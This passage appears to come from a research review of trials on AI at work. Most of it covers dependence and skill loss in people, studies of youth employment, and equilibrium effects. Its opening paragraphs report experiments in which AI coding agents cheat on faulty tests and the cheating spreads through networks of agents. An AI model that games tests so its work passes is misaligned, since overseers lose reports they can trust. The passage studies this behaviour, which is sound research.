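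Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the record cheated, perhaps because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels showing what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

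The 44 and 2 percent figures do not come from a randomized comparison, because whether an agent had a cheating neighbour depended on what nearby agents had already done. Anything else that encouraged cheating in one part of a network would also put cheating agents next to each other. In a separate experiment, for instance, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that the cheat itself spreads.

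Vaid did control whether the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, 12 percent of agents cheated with warnings, and 30 percent did without them. Each figure covers 764 agents from only four networks. Agents in a network influence one another, so the comparison has the same weakness as a trial with a few large divisions. Results also varied between problems and models. On a second problem, no agent cheated despite the planted cheater. In the team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

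### Why agents are easier to randomize than offices

Copies of a model with the same weights and instructions start out the same, so researchers don't need random assignment to balance skill or motivation. They can also control everything an agent sees, which they can't do with office workers, who talk to colleagues, remember past events and have phones. Vaid, for example, could change a cheat's label from "accepted" to "rejected" and leave the cheat itself unchanged.

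Researchers can also decide who is connected to whom in a network of AI agents, and run the same network again from the start. Extra networks take computing time, whereas a firm can't create another 40 divisions. Resetting an agent removes most of what it has picked up. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

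The experiments are direct evidence about groups of AI agents, and they give companies a reason to test agents in teams as well as alone. They are much weaker evidence about people. Vaid compares the results with research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so, but an employee who cheats can lose her job or her colleagues' respect. People in an office also have different views about cheating, whereas each of the large networks contained copies of one model, which are likely to react to a cheat in similar ways. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested piloting experiments with AI agents to find flaws before recruiting people. Paskov and colleagues warn that agents may behave systematically differently from people, and recommend using them to design trials, not to replace them.

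## Can a short trial show lasting dependence or loss of skill?

Researchers can end a trial by taking the AI tool away and measuring how well its users manage without it. In some of these withdrawal tests on adults, people who had just used AI did worse than people who never had it. In others, they did as well or slightly better. Almost all the tests took place within hours of first use, so they reveal little about the effects of using AI for years.

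### What counts as dependence

Unaided performance is the most direct measure of dependence. If U(1) is how well a person works without the tool after a period of using it, and U(0) is how well she would work after the same period if she had never had it, then the loss of skill caused by the tool is the average of U(0) − U(1).

Suppose a new employee produces 90 units a week, and a year of practice without AI would raise this to 100. After a year with AI, she instead produces 120 with the tool and 90 without it. She has kept the skill she started with but missed a year of learning, so her output without AI is 10 units a week lower than it would have been. A withdrawal test needs a control group to detect this gap, because comparing her with her own first week would show no change.

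Refusing to work without the tool is another sign of dependence, but an ambiguous one. The developers who turned down METR's trial may have become dependent on AI, or they may just have known that it saved them time. A clearer sign is that people put in less effort when the tool fails, for example by giving up on problems they would once have worked through.

Relying on a tool can also be sensible if the tool will stay available. In the example, the employee gains 20 units when the tool works and loses 10 when it doesn't, compared with never having had it. If the tool is unavailable for a share p of the time, her average gain is

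20 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

With the tool down 2 percent of the time, she gains 19.4 units, and she is worse off overall only if it is down more than two-thirds of the time. The result is less favorable if a single failure can do serious harm, as in medicine. It is also less favorable if she needs the lost skill to notice the AI's mistakes, because then the loss hurts her work even when the tool is available.

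### Tests within minutes or hours

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. They randomly assigned some participants an assistant running on GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After 5 to 12 problems, these participants lost access to the assistant, and everyone did three more problems without help.

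| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (had AI earlier / never had it) | Skipped (had AI earlier / never had it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though the difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

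The first experiment overstates the effect because its screening removed many of the weakest people from the control group. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test taken before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6.

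In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. This fits the pattern in the school trials, but participants chose how to use the AI. People who said they had ignored it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group, although neither group had help, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with.

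Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget how to subtract fractions. The AI users had practised less during the session, and they may have found it discouraging to go back to working alone. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the session and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping a problem. People might try harder in a job where somebody checks the result.

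In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning on the job by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks in at most 35 minutes with a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant running on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the control group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

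The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Programmers who review AI-written code need this skill, so in this case relying on the tool may weaken people's ability to supervise it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings. Seven people asked the AI only about concepts, and they averaged 65 percent on the quiz, about the same as the control group. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the AI, so the figures are only suggestive.

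In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group data science problems outside their training. There were 573 consultants, according to the abstract. One group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in it. The other group learned to use resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each person attempted two of three 90-minute tasks. On a scale set by the performance of professional data scientists, the ChatGPT group scored 49 points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

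Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. The ChatGPT group did no worse than the control group, so the trial found no loss of skill in the sense defined above, only a gain that disappeared without the tool. However, the ChatGPT group became worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which matters if they have to decide when to trust it. Dropout is a concern, because only 487 of the 986 consultants who took part submitted work on the tasks.

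### Tests that found no loss

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem in an email to their boss. A randomly chosen group was given an assistant running on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among the more educated. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details without AI. The AI users did no worse than the control group, and the less educated ones did 0.17 standard deviations better.

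Two differences from the fraction experiments may explain this. The Argentine participants could earn about $18 in gift cards for good answers, so they had a reason to understand what the AI wrote. Their questions were also about the problem they had just worked on, whereas the fraction tests used new problems. Someone can repeat a good explanation of one company's troubles without being any better at diagnosing another's.

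The same caution applies to *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly gave AI to some of 673 German IT apprentices. Access raised their performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points and did not reduce their understanding of the tasks immediately afterwards. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz describes a trial in which law students who used AI early on did better later, even without it. How people use AI and what they are tested on seem to matter at least as much as whether they had access to it.

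### Ninety days with patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A lottery gave two-thirds of them an AI drafting assistant that Google had not yet released, and the others went without until the study ended. The lawyers drafted patents from made-up inventors' notes after 10 days and again after 90, and attorneys who did not know who had used AI graded the work. Access raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations on day 10 and 0.38 on day 90.

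On day 90, all the lawyers also reviewed and corrected a draft without AI. The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that lawyers who had been using the assistant scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group, a gain in skill rather than a loss. But the gain went to lawyers with at least seven years of experience, who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that junior lawyers did not improve on average and their scores became more spread out. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

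The finding about junior lawyers is based on only 24 people who took the unaided test, 7 of them in the control group, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups of 17 and 7, the standard error of the difference is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45 standard deviations, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The trial could have missed a gain as large as the senior lawyers', or an equally large loss.

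The result also depends on which skill the trial tests. Lawyers who use an AI drafting assistant spend a lot of time correcting its text, so three months of use is good practice for a test of correcting drafts. The same lawyers might do worse than the control group if they had to write a patent without the assistant.

*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study. The preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), had allowed for up to 350. Google ran and funded the study and employed six of the seven researchers, although the attorneys who graded the drafts came from an independent law firm.

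### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from a non-randomized study in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help spot growths in the bowel. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can turn into cancer.

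In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

After the AI arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so it is reasonable to compare examinations with and without AI in that period. But the claim about lost skill compares examinations from before and after the AI arrived. Every clinic in the study got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the apparent loss. In a reply to the study, Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more because they were tired or hurried.

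The examinations with AI fit that explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. If AI usually helps doctors find more, something probably lowered detection in the later period. It could have been the heavier workload, different patients, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose an ability. If AI was the cause, they may instead have got used to looking less carefully, a habit that might disappear soon after they stopped using AI. Clinics could test these explanations by introducing AI in a random order and continuing to schedule some examinations without it.

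### Why weeks cannot stand in for years

Suppose using AI lowers a person's unaided performance by 1 percent a month, and the standard deviation of performance across people is 20 percent of the average. After one month the loss is 0.05 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula used in earlier sections, a trial would need 16 ÷ 0.05², or 6,400 people in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so a one-month trial with 200 people would probably miss it. After two years the loss is 21 percent, and about 15 people in each group would be enough.

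The loss might also level off, or reverse as people learn to use the tool better. Customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for three months kept some of their speed gain during outages, but those who had used it for one month did not. A four-week trial would have missed this benefit. Researchers also can't learn much from a short trial about people who start their careers with AI and never learn to work without it, because most participants learned their skills before the trial.

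Records of AI use cover long periods and huge numbers of users, but they don't show what those users can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between this evidence and controlled studies, which can measure learning but not at the scale at which people now use AI.

Running a trial for years creates another problem, because the models change. The consultants in the trial by Wiles and colleagues had GPT-4, which could not solve their tasks alone. A model that can do the whole task leaves its users less to practise, so it may cause more dependence than GPT-4. Participants who get every update may have used the latest model for only a few weeks when researchers test them. If they keep the original model instead, the trial measures an obsolete product, and they will be tempted to use a better one.

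Randomizing start dates helps a little. If one group started a year ago and another three months ago, and both now use the same model, any difference in their unaided performance comes from the first group's nine extra months of use. That difference still combines the effect of longer use with the effect of having learned on an older model.

Firms also have little reason to keep the comparison going. Alibaba and Microsoft both gave their control groups the tool within months, so neither trial had a comparison group that went a year without it.

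### Long holdout groups

Withholding the tool from a random holdout group after the general release lets researchers keep comparing people with and without it, and the group can be small. If a firm with 10,000 employees holds out 500 and gives them and 500 randomly chosen users the same test without AI, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations.

But the holdout group has to stay intact. In an occupation where 60 percent of staff leave every year, about 80 of the 500 would remain after two years. If users leave at the same rate, the smallest difference the firm could reliably detect rises to 0.44 standard deviations. If 40 percent of the remaining holdouts use another chatbot and it affects them in the same way, the true effect has to be about 0.74 for the firm to detect it reliably, because the measured difference is only 60 percent of the true effect.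 The firm can replace people who leave by assigning new recruits to the holdout group by lottery. It also has to check whether people leave because they don't have the tool, since those who stay would then no longer be comparable with the users.

Following people for a long time can be easy if they leave public records. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomized 34,340 papers that researchers had posted on the preprint server arXiv between January and June 2024. For half of the papers, the researchers received an email with a link to AI-written feedback, and for the other half they received nothing. The analysis covers the 31,020 papers with no new version posted before the emails went out.

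Within a month, the papers with feedback averaged 0.044 revisions, about 13 percent more than the 0.039 for the others. Wang and colleagues then collected the papers both groups of authors posted over the next twelve months and used a detector to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, the estimated share was 15.0 percent for those who had received the feedback and 14.2 percent for those who had not, a small but statistically significant difference.

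The experiment shows that researchers can trace the effects of a single email on tens of thousands of people for a year. It also shows how quickly a control group can take up AI on its own, since the authors who received no feedback ended up using it almost as much as the others. The detector is noisy and covers only abstracts by people who posted another paper. The control group also received no email, so the feedback may have mattered less than the reminder that AI tools exist. To measure dependence rather than just increased use, the researchers would have had to test the authors' writing without AI, which public records don't allow.

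### Taking the tool away at random

When everyone already has the tool, a firm can use a lottery to choose some people who will work without it for a while. This is randomized withdrawal. The gap between those who keep the tool and those who lose it shows how much difference it makes to experienced users, but this gap is not dependence. For the employee in the first example it would be 120 − 90 = 30 units. The original rollout would have shown a gap of 120 − 100 = 20 after a year, and the skill cost is the difference between the two:

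(120 − 90) − (120 − 100) = 100 − 90 = 10

Without the second figure, which requires a control group, the firm can't tell a very useful tool from one that has made people dependent. If it has no control group but randomized the start dates, it can take the tool away from early and late starters at the same time and compare how they do without it. This measures the effect of the early starters' extra months of use, but not the effect of the months both groups had the tool.

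A withdrawal test works only if people stop using AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35 and 25 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers prevented this in later rounds by recording screens. The withdrawal must also last long enough. Someone who is slow on the first day may only be annoyed or out of practice, and if she is back to the control group's level after two weeks, her slow start came from habit rather than lost skill. Firms can run these tests on routine office work, but they should not take a tool away where mistakes would hurt people unless a colleague is there to catch them.

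### Predicting the long run from early results

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to estimate long-term effects without waiting. A surrogate is an early outcome that predicts a later one. Researchers first use older data, in which they can see both, to estimate the expected long-term outcome Y for people with given early outcomes S and background X:

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

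Researchers then run a short trial, measure S for everyone, and calculate h for each person. The predicted long-term effect is the average h in the group with the tool minus the average h in the control group.

This requires the surrogate assumption. If W records whether a person had the tool, the assumption is

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Predicting long-term outcomes from early ones assumes that the tool affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes that researchers measured. Once we know someone's early outcomes and background, knowing whether she had the tool should then tell us nothing more about her long-term outcome. The relationship between early and long-term outcomes must also be the same in the older data as in the trial.

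Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Using only employment in the first year and a half, they could have predicted the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

The method fails if AI improves the early outcome without improving the skill behind it. Suppose a law firm's records from before AI show that junior lawyers whose early drafts scored one standard deviation higher scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on an unaided test two years later. In a three-month trial, AI raises the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations. The surrogate index predicts an unaided gain of 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.30. But good drafts in the old records came from skilled lawyers, and with AI they can come from the tool. If two lawyers hand in equally good drafts and only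 one had AI, the one who worked without it is probably more skilled, so W still helps predict Y and the assumption is false. The method would have been wrong in the same way about the Turkish students who used GPT Base, because their practice scores rose and their exam scores fell.

Testing people without AI early in a trial is a better guide to lasting effects than measuring the work they do with it. The test could still mislead if two people score the same after three months but the one with AI practises less over the next two years. Researchers can check for this only by following at least one group of users and a control group for the whole period, and a result from an older model may not hold for a newer one that does more of the work.

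## What changes when everyone has the tool?

Even a trial that ran for years would miss any change that reached both users and the control group, because comparing the groups cancels it out. The same comparison hid the spillovers in the two invented offices. If AI makes translation cheap, a translator who never uses it also earns less per page. Economists call this an equilibrium effect, a change in wages, prices, hiring or norms that appears only when many people have the tool.

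Suppose 1,000 translators each translate 100 pages a week for $10 a page, and AI lets a translator do 150.

| | Nobody has AI | A few have AI | Almost everyone has AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per page | $10 | $10 | $6 |
| Weekly earnings with AI | – | $1,500 | $900 |
| Weekly earnings without AI | $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 |

A trial with a few translators would show a gain of $500 a week. Once almost everyone has AI, the price has to fall, to $6 in this example, for customers to want all the extra pages. Users still earn $300 more than non-users, so a comparison at that point would again favour AI, even though every translator now earns less than before AI arrived. Customers get about 50 percent more pages for about 10 percent less money.

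Norms can shift in the same way. If a few lawyers use AI to answer emails within the hour, their clients are impressed, but once most lawyers do, clients come to expect it and nobody stands out.

### Jobs that one applicant took from another

A French experiment unrelated to AI shows how large the error can be. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a programme that paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. A caseworker met each job seeker weekly and looked for suitable openings. The agency earned part of its fee only if she found a job lasting six months or more, and another part only if she was still employed six months later.

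The researchers used a saturation design with 235 local labour markets instead of offices, and the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each market ranged from none to all. Nearly 30,000 job seekers took part, and 35 percent of those offered help enrolled, according to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL.

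After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without one in the same areas. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas where the programme helped nobody. People with an offer were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than job seekers in those untouched areas. An ordinary trial would have put the programme's effect at 2.5 points. After twelve months, even the gap within areas had disappeared.

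These estimates are too noisy to show whether the offers left an area worse off overall. At face value, an area where half the eligible people got an offer ended up slightly worse off, since ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 2.1 is about −0.9 points. But the loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a narrower measure, long fixed-term contracts, gives a loss of 1.3 points that could be due to chance. Crépon and colleagues also could not detect larger losses in areas where more people had offers. Losses were largest, however, in the areas with the fiercest competition for jobs, as their theory predicted. J-PAL puts the loss there at 7.7 points.

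In Crépon and colleagues' theory, each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before. When applicants search harder, employers therefore create too few new jobs to absorb them all, and some of the people with caseworkers get jobs that others would have had. This matters most when jobs are scarce. In standard models of unemployment, employers respond to harder searching by creating more vacancies, so one person can find work without taking a job from someone else.

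AI that improves résumés or coaches people for interviews could shift jobs from some applicants to others in the same way. The effect of AI that makes workers more productive is harder to predict, because employers may want more of those workers or fewer. In their study of support agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a firm might hire more novices because the assistant makes them more useful, or might invest in AI that replaces them. Data from a single firm can't show which will happen across the economy.

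### Has AI cost young people jobs?

Economists have looked for these effects in national employment records, and have reached different conclusions partly because they compare different groups of people.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, such as marketing, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours. Using difference-in-differences, they compared chatbot adopters with similar non-adopters in the same occupation, and compared workplaces in the same way. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. According to RFBerlin's summary of the 2026 revision, the result held even for daily users and for people who said they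 saved more than an hour a day.

Adopters did move to new occupations somewhat more often, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. This faster growth is weak evidence of an AI benefit, because people often change occupations for better pay whether or not they use a chatbot.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarizes the latest revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", their study of records from the American payroll company ADP. The study compares occupations instead of users. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower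 than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in the July 2025 data. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and experienced workers show no similar gap.

Both results can be true. Suppose Danish employers cut junior hiring in marketing by 10 percent whether or not their own staff use chatbots, perhaps because their clients now write their own copy. Adopting and non-adopting workplaces would lose the same share of these jobs, so the Danish comparison would show no effect. The same would happen if high interest rates caused the cut. RFBerlin reports that early-career jobs in exposed Danish occupations did fall, but that firms adopting AI did not drive the fall. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms buy chatbots and then hire fewer juniors than their competitors. It doesn't show whether AI reduced hiring across a whole occupation.

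The Danish and American data also cover different periods. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before companies used coding agents widely, and the American gap kept widening after that.

The comparison between occupations has the opposite weakness. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a restaurant, which lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the gap counts her twice. If exposed occupations had employed 40 percent of young workers in 2022, the figures above would imply that total youth employment grew by about 2 percent (0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 1.10 ≈ 1.02), despite the large gap between the groups.

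Those graduates may still be worse off. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which explanations based on interest rates do not predict. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring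 show a gap in the same direction, but they vary more with how the researchers set up the analysis.

A third kind of evidence uses the past as the control group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organization, and the group RAISE US. The report extends the 2005–2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs the old trend would have added to the April 2023 level.

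This figure depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before even without AI, there would be no shortfall. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The report also makes a more specific comparison using job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, but across the economy it hardly changed.

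Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the cause of the gap for young American workers, but the gap itself is harder to dismiss because it has kept growing well after interest rates peaked.

### When anyone can write a good cover letter

A tool can also lose its value because everyone else has it. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak candidates apply for jobs. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes effort and some understanding of the work, so 80 of the strong candidates do it but only 20 of the weak ones. Employers fill 50 interview slots at random from the candidates who sent tailored letters.

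Suppose each tailored letter has a 50 percent chance of getting an interview. If researchers give a few randomly chosen applicants an AI that always writes one, those applicants get interviews 50 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for everyone else. The trial shows that AI doubles an applicant's chances of an interview.

| | Letters written by hand | Everyone has AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate's chance of an interview | 40% | 25% |
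| Weak candidate's chance of an interview | 10% | 25% |
| Share of interviewees who are strong | 80% | 50% |

If everyone gets the AI, there are 200 tailored letters for the same 50 slots, so the average applicant gains nothing. Strong candidates lose the advantage their letters gave them, and employers have one less way to recognize them.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found signs of this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts by writing proposals. They measured how closely each proposal matched the job. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored proposals, and afterwards they were not. They then built a model of the market and simulated hiring when written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent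 less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

The change in what employers paid for was observed, though other things on the platform may have changed at the same time. The 19 and 14 percent figures come from the simulation, which assumes that letters have become worthless and that employers find no substitute. Employers can respond with tests, interviews or paid trial tasks, which cost more but are harder to fake.

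Workers may also look for other ways to stand out. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studies public projects owned by American companies before and after GitHub Copilot's launch in June 2022. It compares developers whose programming languages Copilot handled well with developers who used other languages. Senior developers with more exposure to AI wrote more code. Exposed juniors instead started more original projects, which Ye interprets as a response to code becoming weaker proof of skill. They were also 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative tended to move up and those who had mainly written code tended to move down. Promotions inside firms showed no such pattern, which fits Ye's interpretation because a current employer already knows how good its developers are. However, other differences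 between programming languages could also have affected who got hired.

### Models that learn from their users

AI can also change as people use it, because companies train new models partly on what people write. In the customer support study, the top agents whose chats train the assistant followed its suggestions more over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that later versions may therefore be worse at solving new problems. Comparing agents with and without the assistant could not detect this decline, because every agent using it would have the same weaker version.

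Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, turn this concern into a mathematical model. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train models on the output of earlier models. In their model, people work in pairs on a shared product. Each person can do her part by hand, have AI do it, or do nothing. Doing it by hand costs her c_h and adds b/2 to what each partner receives. Using AI costs her only c_a and adds a/2, where

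a = b − m·x

Here x is the share of people who use AI, and m measures how quickly its quality falls as use spreads.

One of their examples sets b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2. Without AI, everyone works by hand and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI gets 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, because the AI is still as good as human work. More people switch, and its quality falls, until using AI is no better than working by hand. This happens at

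x = 2 × (c_h − c_a) ÷ m = 0.5

At that point both groups get 2.25. A trial at the start would show that AI adds 0.5, but one at the end would show no difference between users and non-users, even though everyone is 0.25 worse off than before AI existed.

The reasoning does not depend on these numbers. People who still work by hand make the same effort as before but end up with less, because some of their partners now contribute worse work. AI users do no better than people who work by hand, or more people would switch. The model therefore predicts a loss whenever people would have done a task without AI and some still do it by hand once everyone has settled into a routine. If quality falls slowly, with m = 0.4, everyone switches to AI and gets 2.6, a small gain.

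Judging AI one task at a time can also mislead. Baumann and colleagues pair a task like this one, which they call "poetry", with "busy-work" such as transcription, which nobody would do by hand and where using AI barely lowers quality. With the values from their examples, AI raises the payoff by 1.6 in busy-work and lowers it by 0.25 in poetry. If people spend a fifth of their time on busy-work, AI's overall effect is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.12. But people who get used to AI in one task may use it in the other. If habit makes everyone work the same way in both, the average payoff falls from 2.3 without AI to 2.0 with it. Some of that loss comes from assuming that, without AI, the same habits would have made people do the busy-work by hand.

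Baumann and colleagues did not fit their model to data, and its conclusions depend on m. So far, language models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread across the internet, probably because developers filter their training data and have found better ways to train. Still, their model shows why a series of successful trials, each covering one task, would not rule out a loss.

### Randomizing firms, regions and markets

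Researchers can capture more of these effects by randomizing larger units. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports an experiment with about 500 start-ups, in which a random half learned how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms found more uses for AI and earned more revenue. Because the experiment randomized whole firms, the result includes effects that a trial among individuals would miss, such as changes in how teams divide their work.

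Randomizing whole firms makes the estimate less precise, because each firm counts only once and firms differ widely. Suppose the standard deviation of revenue across start-ups is twice the average. An experiment with 250 firms in each group could then reliably detect a difference of about 50 percent, but detecting a difference of 20 percent would take about 1,600 firms per group. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from competitors outside the experiment, just as some French graduates got jobs that others would have had.

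Randomizing by region would capture that competition if firms compete mostly with others in their own region. The French experiment came close, because young job seekers look for work mostly near home. It ran from 2007 to 2010 and needed 235 areas and a government willing to leave some of them out for comparison. An AI trial would be harder to run. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, so researchers could not keep it out of a region, though they could randomize subsidies or training. Many of the markets that AI affects, such as software and translation, are also national or global, so a fall in prices would reach the control regions too.

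### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event gives a tool to some people, or takes it away, in a way that resembles a lottery. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the coding output of GitHub users in Italy and in other European countries before and after the block. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users did worse on routine tasks. Cruces and colleagues list the study among those in which AI helped experienced people more, the reverse of what most workplace trials have found.

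Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected a whole country at once, which no researcher could have arranged. Researchers also didn't have to pay for it, though Italians lost access to the tool. But a month is far too short for wages or hiring to change, and the rest of the world kept ChatGPT, so the price of code didn't change. Some Italians got around the block with software that hides a user's location, which makes the measured effect smaller. And since only one country lost access, anything else that happened in Italy that April would look like an effect of the ban.

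### Adding an economic model to a trial

Economists can also use a trial to measure what a tool does for one person, and a model to work out what happens when everyone has it. In the translation example, the trial shows that AI multiplies a translator's output by A = 1.5. The model needs one more number, the price elasticity of demand η, which is the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. If the number of translators stays the same and η is constant, AI multiplies their earnings by

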